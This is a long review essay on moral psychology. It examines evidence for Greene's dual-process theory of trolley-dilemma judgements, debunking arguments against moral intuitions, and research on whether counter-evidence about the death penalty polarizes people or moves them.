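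Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, point out that the 2001 brain-scan study compared kinds of story, not kinds of answer, so it can't show that people who approve and people who disapprove use different parts of the brain. A 2004 study by Greene's team did compare answers. When people approved of personal harm, they showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps people control their thoughts. But this region is also active in many other tasks, so this is weak evidence that people were weighing costs and benefits. In the same study, activity in an area linked to emotion also predicted utilitarian answers, and Greene's team admitted that this ruled out any simple pairing of utilitarian judgement with thought and other judgement with feeling.

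Patients with brain damage provide better evidence for the emotional half of the theory. In a 2007 study, six people with the ventromedial prefrontal damage that Haidt had written about judged dilemmas like the footbridge case, and they gave about five times as many utilitarian answers as healthy people. Greene thinks they no longer feel the reaction that stops most people. The sample was small, and critics think a single process could also explain the pattern. Even if Greene is right, the study shows only what happens when a feeling is missing, not that healthy people who approve of pushing reached that judgement by reasoning.

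### Distraction and haste

To test the reasoning half of the theory directly, researchers have to interfere with people's thinking. Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008) did this in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*. While participants read each dilemma, digits scrolled across the screen, and they had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Psychologists call this kind of distraction cognitive load. If utilitarian answers require controlled thinking, load should make them slower, rarer, or both.

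Cognitive load slowed people's utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones. Greene regards this as strong evidence that the two kinds of answer rely on different processes, since it is hard to see why load would otherwise delay only one of them. But people gave utilitarian answers just as often under load as without it, and that result matters more for the question of whether thinking changes moral verdicts.

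Later researchers looked for a change in the answers themselves. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög and colleagues, 2016) reports two large experiments. In the first, 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judged four dilemmas. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. In the second, 311 Swedish students judged the dilemmas after a tiring attention task or an easy version of it, and some also had to remember a seven-digit number. In the fumes dilemma, a hospital watchman can divert deadly gas from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the lifeboat dilemma, the only way to keep the boat afloat is to throw an injured person overboard. The table gives the percentage who said the harmful act was morally right.

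| Dilemma | Hurried | Delayed | Load | No load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66 | 59 | 67 | 72 |
| Footbridge | 25 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Fumes | 59 | 55 | 69 | 80 |
| Lifeboat, victim will die anyway | 46 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Lifeboat, victim might live | not used | not used | 23 | 18 |
| Average | 48.6 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 50.7 |

Neither average difference is statistically significant. The clearest single effect was on the footbridge, where hurried people were more willing to push the stranger, contrary to Greene's prediction. Haste did seem to make people less careful. In a separate session, 34 per cent of hurried people and 18 per cent of the others chose the wrong bowl in a jellybean puzzle, in which the bowl with more winning beans offers worse odds. Still, some people who answered the dilemmas quickly may not have understood them.

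The lifeboat rows contain a much larger difference, unrelated to speed. In the first version of the story, the victim was going to die whatever happened. The researchers noticed this and changed it for a second group of students, and approval fell from around 70 per cent to around 20. The comparison is rough because different students saw the two versions, but this one relevant fact evidently mattered far more than any distraction. One would expect this if people's verdicts respond to reasons, whether they reach them quickly or slowly.

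Other tests had equally mixed results. *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks* (Houston, 2010), a Harvard master's thesis, described four online experiments with memory tasks, time pressure and similar methods, none of which made utilitarian answers rarer. Trémolière and Bonnefon found that cognitive load reduced utilitarian answers when sacrificing one person saved five, but not when it saved 500. They took this to mean that people can see the benefit of saving 500 without much thought. Critics think load may instead make people *more* sensitive to the number of lives, because the larger number made a difference only when people were distracted or hurried.

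A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 experiments from 44 papers, with 14,003 participants. Experimenters tried to discourage careful thought with mental load, time pressure or exhaustion (one team kept people awake for 53 hours), or to encourage it with instructions and puzzles. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicts, but it was only 0.06 standard deviations and just missed statistical significance. Where opinion splits evenly, an effect of that size would move about two people in a hundred from one answer to the other. It was no larger in the personal dilemmas that Greene considers the best test. Small studies that went against the theory also seem to be missing from the journals, and a standard correction for this lowered the estimate to −0.02.

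A defender of Greene can object that many of the experiments failed to change how people thought. Only about half checked whether they had. Among those whose checks confirmed a change, the average effect rose to 0.11, which was significant but still small. But if the methods don't work, the experiments aren't evidence for Greene's theory either. Experiments that combined several methods should have been the most powerful, but their average effect was slightly and significantly in the opposite direction from the one Greene predicts.

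### Which answer comes first?

The theory might survive these results if utilitarian answers at least came later in thinking, as a correction to a first reaction. The artefact in the 2001 study left this question open. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay saw a further problem with comparing the speed of answers, because people generally take longer to give an answer that is unusual for them. A person who rarely approves of sacrifice will approve slowly for reasons unrelated to correcting an intuition. So in 2017 they analysed 26 sets of data, compared the two answers at the point where a given person was equally likely to give either, and found that both took the same time.

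Their explanation fits a pattern Greene found in the 2008 data. When nothing distracted them, participants who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than deontological ones, while those who seldom gave utilitarian answers gave them more slowly. Greene suggested that some further process speeds up the answers of habitual utilitarians. Baron and Gürçay do not need to assume such a process. On their view, both answers are available from the start, and people weigh one against the other.

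Koop found similar evidence by tracking mouse movements. Participants moved the pointer from the centre of the screen to one of two answers in the upper corners. If someone feels drawn to the answer they don't choose, the path curves towards it. The paths curved more when saving lives conflicted with avoiding harm, and they curved as much for people who refused the sacrifice as for people who accepted it.

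Bence Bago and Wim De Neys devised a more direct method in 2019. Participants quickly gave the first answer that came to mind, then answered the same problem again with time to reconsider. If slow thinking corrects a deontological first reaction, most final utilitarian answers should follow an initial deontological one. Participants switched from a deontological to a utilitarian answer in about 11 per cent of cases. They gave a utilitarian answer both times in about 74 per cent and a deontological answer both times in about 10 per cent. Of all final utilitarian answers, 87.5 per cent followed an initial utilitarian answer.

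These figures count against the idea that people need to deliberate to reach a utilitarian verdict, but deliberation may still play a part. When people did change their minds, they moved towards the utilitarian answer roughly twice as often as away from it. The method also can't show whether a fast utilitarian answer is an intuition in its own right or the product of earlier thinking about similar cases.

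Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, asked whether people who refuse to kill one person to save five notice that killing would save more lives. They wrote some dilemmas in which killing one saves five, and reversed others so that killing five saves one. Nobody has a reason to act in the reversed versions, so people should feel no conflict. In three studies, people who refused to kill in the ordinary dilemmas were less confident than people who refused in the reversed ones. Apparently they had noticed the five lives at stake and still decided against saving them. This loss of confidence was just as large when participants had to memorise a complicated pattern of dots at the same time. The memory task should have reduced it if noticing the five lives took deliberate effort.

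Białek and De Neys conclude that fast thinking produces both a deontological and a utilitarian intuition. De Neys has since extended the argument to theories of fast and slow thinking in general, including those about logic and probability. According to most of these theories, only slow thinking produces the cleverer answer. But if fast thinking produces only one answer, it isn't clear what would prompt anybody to stop and think. De Neys proposes instead that fast thinking produces several answers of different strengths, and that people start to deliberate when two are about equally strong. Deliberation might then change a verdict, confirm it, or just produce a justification for it, as Haidt would expect.

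### Two motives behind one answer

All these experiments count answers, and one answer can come from different motives. A person who would push the stranger may care a great deal about the five lives, or may simply not mind hurting people. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation to separate the two. It adds a second set of dilemmas in which the harm does more damage than it prevents, such as killing someone to avert a minor injury. Someone guided by consequences will reject the harm there and accept it in the usual dilemmas, while someone averse to harm will reject it in both. The method estimates the strength of the first tendency (U) and of the second (D) from two figures:

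U = share of harms rejected when they don't pay − share rejected when they do

D = share of harms rejected when they do pay ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose Anna and Ben both reject half the sacrifices that save more lives. An ordinary test would give them the same score. But Anna also rejects 90 per cent of the harms whose benefits don't outweigh them, while Ben rejects only 60 per cent. Anna's concern for consequences, U, is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her concern about harm, D, is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. For Ben, U is 0.1 and D is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. Anna cares more than Ben about both consequences and harm, but the two concerns cancel out in the ordinary dilemmas.

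Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load lowered U but not D, as Greene's theory predicts. The 2024 meta-analysis also included 12 studies of this type, with 2,577 participants. The average effect on U was 0.11 standard deviations, which was again in the predicted direction but not statistically significant.

Process dissociation also helps interpret evidence about who gives utilitarian answers. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies with 4,204 people, which measured reasoning with questionnaires about thinking style, performance tests and scans of brain structure. People who were better at reasoning, or more inclined to do it, leaned more towards utilitarian answers but were no less averse to causing harm than others. This counts against the suspicion that clever people approve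 of the sacrifice because they care less about causing harm.

Bostyn and colleagues, however, found no relationship between intelligence and utilitarian answers (a correlation of −0.02 among 675 people). This is compatible with the finding from Patil's team, which measured the inclination and the ability to think together, if only the inclination matters. Neither finding shows that thinking causes the answers. People who enjoy puzzles may also have had more schooling or more practice with hypothetical cases, and they may be more willing to accept a story's odd premises. Experiments that tried to change how much people thought could have settled this, but they found very little effect.

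Gawronski and colleagues later argued that process dissociation misses a third tendency, a general reluctance to act. In most sacrificial dilemmas, refusing the harm also means doing nothing, so someone who is merely reluctant to act can appear to be following a moral rule. Their CNI model adds cases in which a moral rule requires people to act, and estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). The model applies these in order. Suppose someone faces 100 cases like the footbridge. They push in 20 because of the consequences, and refuse in half of the remaining 80 because of moral norms. In the last 40 neither matters, and they do nothing in 24 and act in 16. An ordinary analysis would count all 64 refusals as deontological, although more than a third came from reluctance to act.

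With this model, Gawronski's group has found that asking people to think about the reasons for their choices made them more sensitive to moral norms. Greene's theory would not lead us to expect this, since it links slow thinking to concern for consequences. The result makes sense if reflection reminds people that there are rules against killing and that those rules serve a purpose.

Quinlan and Cohen doubt that either model can test the theory. Both models assume that a particular answer expresses a particular kind of reasoning, and that people who reason that way never make mistakes. They would therefore classify someone who wants to save the most lives, but misjudges which option does so, as not having attended to consequences. Quinlan and Cohen also object that the two categories leave out everything else a person might be doing, such as asking what a decent person would do, or guessing.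 If half the participants push and half refuse, they may be reasoning in two different ways, or they may all be reasoning in the same way about a question they find very hard.

### Greene's revised theory

Greene has defended the theory partly by loosening it. In 2009, Greene argued that the claim that two systems compete doesn't depend on any particular account of what triggers the emotional one, so it could be true even if the distinction between personal and impersonal harm was wrong. More recently, Greene has described the two systems using terms from research on learning, following proposals that Fiery Cushman and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett made in 2013.

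In model-free learning, an animal or a person values an action according to how it turned out before. In model-based learning, they work out what the action would lead to in the current situation. A child who shoves other children sees them cry and gets punished, and eventually shoving feels bad in itself, even when it would do some good. In the footbridge case, this learned aversion conflicts with a calculation of the action's results. Few people have had similar experiences with railway switches, so in the switch case there is little aversion to conflict with the calculation.

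This version explains the difference between the two cases better than a general contrast between emotion and reason does. It also accounts for fast utilitarian answers, because working out that five is more than one takes almost no time. But it no longer clearly predicts that haste or distraction will change people's answers, which was the original theory's most testable claim. Quinlan and Cohen argue that the theory was always too vague about how the two processes compete, and that its defenders can explain away a failed experiment by saying that the story didn't provoke enough emotion. A precise account of what people have learned about different actions would help, since it could predict people's judgements on untested cases.

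### From trolleys to abortion

Even a complete explanation of how people judge trolley cases might not explain much about their other moral judgements. For one thing, answers to imaginary dilemmas are an uncertain guide to behaviour. In a 2018 experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, some participants stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. They believed that the five would get a painful but harmless electric shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the one. Of these participants, 16 per cent let the five be shocked, while 34 per cent of those who only read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to standard dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice.

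The dilemmas also capture only part of what utilitarians believe. Patil and colleagues note that utilitarianism also requires people to help strangers as much as they help their own families, and that a willingness to sacrifice one person for five doesn't measure this. The original dilemmas are only loosely connected to moral philosophy. Quinlan and Cohen describe a study in which five professional philosophers judged that fewer than half of the dilemmas in a set based on Greene's involved a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

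Some real moral questions are structured like sacrificial dilemmas. Patil and colleagues give the example of whether to abort a fetus to save the mother's life. But people who disagree about abortion in general mostly disagree about things that are given in a trolley problem, such as who counts as a person and what will happen to them. Someone who wants to judge capital punishment by its consequences can't simply count lives either, because deterrence studies haven't established how many lives executions save, if any, and slower thinking can't supply that number.

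People also often have views on contested moral questions before a study begins. Hardly anyone has a settled opinion on the footbridge dilemma before a psychologist asks about it, and no party or church campaigns on it. But someone who opposes abortion may have been hearing the arguments for twenty years, so having thirty-five seconds more or less to think is unlikely to change their answer.

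## Is a moral judgement that rests on intuition therefore irrational?

Someone who has heard the arguments about abortion for twenty years may still oppose it mainly because it strikes them as wrong. People also recognise faces and hear grammatical errors at once, and they are usually right, so a critic who calls the judgement irrational has to show that moral intuition in particular is a poor guide. Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have both argued this about a large class of moral intuitions.

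### The debunking argument

Singer (2005) writes in *Ethics and Intuitions* that for most of human prehistory, people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, strangling or clubbing. He thinks humans evolved strong emotional reactions to that kind of violence, and that the thought of pushing the stranger off the footbridge triggers them. The thought of hitting a railway switch doesn't, because railways are too recent for humans to have evolved a similar reaction. If this is why people judge the two cases differently, Singer sees no point in looking for a principle that justifies the difference, because he thinks it can't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

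Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it comes from. One version runs like this:

1. The intuition that it is wrong to push the stranger responds to the physical closeness of the harm.
2. Physical closeness makes no moral difference.
3. If an intuition responds to something that makes no moral difference, it is not evidence about what is right.
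4. So the intuition is not evidence that pushing the stranger is wrong.

In another version of the argument, evolution gave people the intuition because it helped their ancestors survive and have children, and would have done so whether or not the intuition was true, so the intuition is again no evidence.

Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), illustrates the argument with a woman called Alice who goes on many dates. She says she likes or dislikes her dates because they are witty, kind or self-absorbed, but she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody under it. Her friends can suspect that she just likes tall people without examining each of her reasons. Greene thinks philosophers are in Alice's position when they build theories of rights to explain why one may hit the switch but not push the stranger, because they keep reaching the conclusions their emotions had already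 led them to.

Greene also applies the argument to retribution, which is relevant to the death penalty. On this account, the desire to punish evolved because punishment kept people cooperating. People evolved to find punishment satisfying in itself, much as they enjoy food without thinking about nutrition, rather than to work out when it would secure the benefits of cooperation. They therefore want to punish even when it will do no good. Greene concludes that retributive theories like Kant's are probably rationalisations of this desire.

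The argument in a later paper, *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014), depends more on experience. Greene compares moral intuitions to a camera's automatic settings and conscious reasoning to its manual mode. Intuitions work well on problems that people, their culture or their ancestors have met many times. Greene argues that it would be a kind of miracle if they also worked well on unfamiliar problems, so people should rely more on conscious reasoning there. It isn't always obvious which problems are unfamiliar, though. Societies have punished killers for thousands of years, but prisons that can safely hold a murderer for life are fairly new, and they remove one of the old reasons for execution.

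### Does the psychology do any work?

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that even if something like Greene's dual-process theory is true, it gives no reason to distrust deontological intuitions. Showing that these intuitions are emotional doesn't discredit them, since many philosophers think emotions help people notice what matters. Showing that they are mental shortcuts doesn't discredit them either, since some shortcuts, such as adding a number's digits to test whether it is divisible by three, never fail. Psychologists can show that people's shortcuts about probability often go wrong because they know the right answers to probability problems, but they have no comparable set of known answers to moral problems.

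Berker thinks the numbered argument rests on the moral claim in step 2. If closeness makes no moral difference, an intuition that responds to it is suspect whether or not it comes from an emotional part of the brain, and if closeness does make a difference, no brain scan could show otherwise. Suppose researchers found that a brain area that is active when people make a certain logical mistake is also active when they judge that infanticide is wrong. That alone would be no reason to give up the judgement. It might prompt someone to look for a similar mistake in the judgement, and if they found one, the mistake itself would be the reason to give the judgement up.

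Singer and Greene both accept that they need a moral premise, so Berker hasn't exposed a hidden one. Berker's criticism also has less force against behavioural experiments than against brain scans. Step 1 is a claim about what people's intuitions respond to, and people can't reliably discover this by introspection, as Alice's case suggests.

But the evidence for step 1 turned out to be shaky. Greene's team later found that people object to footbridge-like harms when the agent both intends the harm and inflicts it with their own muscular force. Intention is much harder to dismiss as irrelevant than closeness. Berker notes that participants in the same study who doubted that pushing the man would save the five were more likely to call it wrong. Doubt about whether a killing will save anyone is a good reason not to kill.

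*Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019), by the philosopher Joshua May, turns this into a general objection to arguments that try to discredit a great many moral beliefs at once. May developed the objection, called the "Debunker's Dilemma", with Victor Kumar. Plainly irrelevant features usually have little influence on people's verdicts, while features with a lot of influence usually turn out to be relevant, at least in some contexts. For example, a bad smell has nothing to do with right and wrong, but the disgust it causes barely affects moral judgement. Disgust at a corrupt politician does affect moral judgement, but it is a response to the corruption.

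A utilitarian can answer that intention is irrelevant too, because only results matter. But utilitarians and their opponents disagree about exactly this, and the experiments don't help to settle it.

### Would the argument undermine utilitarianism too?

Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) raises two problems for the argument that moral intuitions are unreliable because of their evolutionary origins. First, the argument assumes there are objective moral truths, since otherwise there would be nothing for our intuitions to get wrong. Second, if evolution shaped our moral beliefs without regard to those truths, this casts doubt on all beliefs about what is good or right, including those utilitarians rely on.

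Singer tries to exempt the belief that five deaths are worse than one from evolutionary explanation. Evolution gave people concern for their relatives and for those who return favours, but Singer sees no way it could have produced concern for strangers simply as human beings. So the belief that everyone's good matters equally may come from reason. Berker finds this hard to believe. Even if Singer is right, utilitarians also need a view about what is good or bad for people, and evolution is an obvious possible source of that view, since an animal that didn't mind pain wouldn't live long.

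Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, presses this point against a later version of the argument by Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that people may favour their own interests or their own families, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. If the belief about suffering can be defended in spite of its origin, a similar defence may be available for favouring one's family. Greene had raised a related question, which he left open, about whether people should feel uneasy about loving their own children more than others once they learn that this helped to spread their genes.

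The version about origins therefore seems to prove too much. Steps 1 and 2 are safer when applied to one intuition at a time, using a feature that both sides agree is irrelevant. In May's hypothetical example, researchers find that most people object to harming pets but not to factory farming, mainly because pets are cute. People who eat meat can hardly say that cuteness gives an animal its moral standing. May doesn't know whether research would bear this out. The same uncertainty applies to Greene's example of rich people who would rescue a drowning child in front of them but ignore starving children abroad. Almost everyone agrees that distance as such doesn't matter, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason people treat the two cases differently.

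### Intuitions as trained skills

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 that moral intuitions are more like the judgement of an experienced professional than the long-fixed reflexes that Singer's account suggests. On this view, feelings of unease or approval reflect what a person has learned over a lifetime about how actions turn out and how people respond to them. People can therefore sense things that they couldn't list. This would explain why so many people distrust the story of Julie and Mark.

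May adds that much of this processing counts as reasoning even though it is unconscious. When a film opens with a man and a woman in separate rooms of the same house, both looking tired and angry, viewers realise without consciously working through the steps that they are a couple who have just had a fight. May thinks people draw similar unconscious inferences about how much harm an act did and how responsible the agent was for it. Feelings often come after these inferences. In one study, people had little sympathy for a student who missed classes because she had left town with friends, but plenty for one who had been in a car accident.

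Conscious reasoning can also train later intuitions, as with the imagined student who argued their way out of eating meat and came to feel revulsion at a steak. The philosopher Hanno Sauer calls such reactions "educated intuitions". May notes that people who become vegetarians for moral reasons are more likely to end up disgusted by meat, which is some evidence for educated intuitions, although some of these people may have found meat unpleasant to begin with. In 2006 the psychologist Cordelia Fine argued that people can also interrupt their automatic judgements if they are motivated to.

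Whether training produces good intuitions depends on the feedback. A doctor who misjudges a patient often finds out. Someone who misjudges a moral question may hear only whether their neighbours agree, so they can become practised at making the same mistakes as their neighbours. Singer similarly argues that people who have given up Christianity may keep intuitions about abortion, suicide and euthanasia that they learned from Christian parents and teachers. Learning an intuition this way doesn't show whether it is right or wrong.

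In a 2009 paper, Fine and the philosopher Jeanette Kennett therefore argued that a reaction counts as a moral judgement in the full sense only if the person could reflect on it and give it up if they found it unjustified. This demanding standard allows for fast verdicts, but it rules out the verdict of someone who would go on condemning a practice whatever they learned about it.

### Order, wording and other irrelevant features

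Stability across irrelevant changes is easier to test, most simply by changing the order in which people read two stories. Most people approve of hitting the switch if they read that case first. *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments* (Klenk, 2021) reports that people approve less often if they have just condemned the footbridge killing. They may be trying to treat like cases alike, but their verdict on the switch then depends on which story the experimenter put first.

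The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from order effects. In 2012 they found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as other people, and that it influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015 they found that making some participants wait before answering and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who specialised in the issue, or who said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected.

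Order is one of many influences. Klenk reviewed 53 articles on sacrificial dilemmas and found 36 "situational factors" that changed people's answers, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, or 0.36 without the most extreme results. For instance, people give more utilitarian answers when they read a dilemma in a foreign language or are in a good mood.

Klenk's review includes any circumstance that doesn't change which option is utilitarian, so its long list is not a count of mistakes. Some of these circumstances matter morally on almost any view, such as whether the victims face death or a lesser injury. Others matter on many views, such as whether the agent intends the harm or is related to the victims. Most of the effects appeared only in personal dilemmas like the footbridge case.

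The averages are probably too high as well. Klenk found signs that journals had published positive results more readily than null ones. In the review, distraction and time pressure each have an effect of about 0.35, but in the larger 2024 meta-analysis of such experiments the effect is 0.06. The average effect of order, 0.45, comes from only five studies with 1,042 people, and may also turn out smaller in a larger analysis.

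May thinks that changes of order leave the great majority of moral beliefs untouched, citing the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton's 2016 analysis of the published experiments. There are striking exceptions. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described a programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when they described the same programme as letting 400 die. May thinks most framing effects are far smaller.

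### How large an effect would justify distrust?

If opinion on a case is evenly divided and the order of the stories has an effect size of 0.45, about 59 people in 100 will approve of the act after reading them in one order, and about 41 after reading them in the other. If order shifts everyone in the same direction, it changes the verdicts of about 18 people, and the other 82 would give the same answer in either order.

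Suppose, generously, that the 82 are right, and that the 18 are right half the time, as if they had tossed a coin. Then 91 of the 100 verdicts are correct. If people are equally accurate whether the act is right or wrong, a verdict of "wrong" is about ten times as likely when the act is wrong as when it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.91 ÷ 0.09). In general, if an irrelevant feature decides a share *s* of the verdicts, this ratio can't be higher than (2 − *s*) ÷ *s*.

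| Share of verdicts the irrelevant feature decides | Highest possible accuracy | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 91% | 10 |
| 50% | 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 |

An intuition is worthless as evidence at a ratio of 1 and weak well before that. There is no sharp threshold, but it seems reasonable to distrust a kind of intuition once irrelevant features decide about half the verdicts, as the wording did in the disease problem. When opinion is evenly divided, this takes an effect of about 1.35 standard deviations, three times the average effect of order. In Klenk's review, only the use of personal force, at 1.27, comes close to this in more than a single small study, and Greene and his critics disagree about whether personal force is irrelevant.

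Smaller effects can add up. If five unrelated features each decided 18 per cent of verdicts, only about 37 people in 100 would be affected by none of them, and the ratio would fall to about 2. Nobody knows how many such features affect someone thinking about abortion at home, as opposed to someone reading trolley stories for an experimenter.

All these figures are upper limits, because they assume that every stable verdict is correct. A prejudice can be stable too. In a society where everyone thinks that women shouldn't vote, changing the order of the questions wouldn't change the answers, and they would all be wrong.

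May takes the sceptical argument from disagreement much more seriously than debunking. If someone thinks their opponents are as likely as they are to be right about the death penalty, it is hard to see how they can claim to *know* that their own intuition is correct. Many people will reply that their opponents are less likely to be right, because loyalty or wishful thinking has distorted the opponents' view of the facts. They need evidence for this, and their opponents are probably accusing them of the same thing.

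## Does contrary evidence move people or harden them?

The best-known evidence that people distort facts to suit their side comes from an experiment about the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with firm views, half for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the students first saw only the result, then read about the method, critics' objections and the investigators' replies.

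Supporters of the death penalty rated how well each study was done on a scale from −8 to 8, giving 1.5 to the one that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. At the end, supporters said they had become 1.5 points more in favour, and opponents 1.7 points more opposed. The same mixed evidence had apparently pushed the two groups further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarization.

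Halfway through, when the students had seen only the bare results, both camps said they had moved towards each study's conclusion. Supporters said the unwelcome study had made them 0.7 points less favourable. After reading the details and criticisms, they said the same study had made them 0.7 points more favourable. The criticisms seem to have helped them dismiss a result that had at first swayed them.

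### Asking people how much they have changed

The researchers asked the students how much their views had changed, rather than measuring those views before and after the reading. An accurate answer required students to remember exactly what they used to think. A supporter who has just spent half an hour finding fault with a study may say "more in favour" when they are annoyed but no more in favour than before. People are poor at explaining their own behaviour, as Haidt's example of the electric shocks suggests, and they may be no better at judging changes in their own opinions.

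Later researchers checked whether evidence polarizes people by asking for their opinions twice. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization on capital punishment when people reported how their own views had changed, but not when the researchers compared their opinions directly. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found that polarization did occur but was infrequent. Some apparent polarization came from people who started out neutral and settled on a moderate position, which does not suggest that they were closed-minded.

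### Arguing with the other side

The political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, also found the 1979 measure unconvincing, but they still expected people to polarize. They suspected that earlier experiments had used arguments too dull to provoke anyone. So they used interest groups' own arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and measured opinions before and after with six questions each time.

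Researchers ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students, and told everyone to be even-handed. In one task, students rated four arguments on each side. Those with strong opinions or good political knowledge rated the arguments for their own side as stronger, and spent 25 to 50 per cent longer on the ones they disagreed with. The researchers learned how students used the extra time by asking some of them to write down their thoughts. These students had far more to say about the arguments they disagreed with, and almost all of it was hostile.

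In another task, students could choose eight of sixteen arguments to read, each labelled with its source. Knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control typically read six from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

Opinions became more extreme among the knowledgeable, the committed and those who had treated the arguments most one-sidedly. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated the affirmative action arguments, opinions became about 27 per cent more extreme. This is better evidence than the 1979 study offers. But someone who chooses to read six arguments against gun control and two in favour, and then becomes more opposed, has moved in the direction of what they read. The bias was in their choice of reading. That can't explain the change in the rating task, where everyone read four arguments on each side. Still, the experiment had no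 comparison group of students who thought about the issue without reading any arguments, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking hard about an issue they already care about.

### Corrections that seemed to backfire

A stronger claim is that evidence can push people in the opposite direction, which researchers call a backfire effect, or backlash. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, and some versions included a correction. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2016), conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did.

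The finding became famous and was exaggerated as it spread. ABC News summarised it as showing that people ignore or twist any fact that contradicts their beliefs. Nyhan (2021) later pointed out in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that backfire had appeared in only two of the team's five studies.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 topics. They corrected misleading statements by politicians of both parties and found no correction that backfired. Corrections significantly improved people's beliefs on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). An earlier version of the work, with 8,100 people and 36 topics, had found backfire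 on one topic, again Iraq's weapons, but one such result in 36 could easily be chance.

These corrections concerned facts, so they have limited bearing on moral questions. In one case, participants read a claim by the Republican Paul Ryan that Barack Obama stood for an unqualified right to abortion. The correction was that the number of abortions had fallen throughout Obama's first term. A reader could accept this without giving up Ryan's description of Obama, let alone their own view of abortion.

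In a later study with Wood and Porter, Nyhan and Reifler corrected a claim by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both presidential candidates. Nyhan now considers backfire "extremely rare in practice".

### Giving different people different evidence

The 1979 experiment had another flaw besides its measure of change. All 48 students read one study on each side, so nobody could tell what effect either study had on its own. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed both flaws. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked 1,659 of them about capital punishment. They then invited back those with clear and consistent views, and 686 took part, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

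Each participant read two randomly assigned, invented research reports adapted from the 1979 originals. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data showed no clear pattern. Before and after reading, participants rated their support for the death penalty and their belief that it reduces crime, each on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each additional report of a given kind changed their ratings.

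| Group and report | Belief that it reduces crime | Support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, report that it reduces crime | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Supporters, report that it increases crime | −0.36 | −0.33 |
| Opponents, report that it reduces crime | +0.31 | +0.07 |
| Opponents, report that it increases crime | −0.20 | −0.04 |

All eight figures are in the direction the report's conclusion would suggest, though four of them (the 0.12, the 0.01 and both figures for opponents' support) are too small to distinguish from zero. On both sides, the unwelcome report changed beliefs about crime more than the welcome one did. This may be partly because people who already agreed with a report had less room to move towards it. Even so, if people resisted unwelcome evidence and readily accepted the rest, we would expect the welcome report to have changed their beliefs more.

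The evidence changed beliefs about deterrence more than it changed support for the death penalty, especially among opponents. Among both supporters and opponents, people who read two reports that the death penalty reduces crime ended up about one point higher on the belief scale than people who read two reports that it increases crime. The same difference in reading changed support by 0.68 points among supporters but only 0.23 among opponents, who averaged below 2 on the support scale and had plenty of room to rise. Opponents accepted some of the evidence about crime but went on opposing executions almost as firmly, as one would expect of people whose objection never depended on deterrence.

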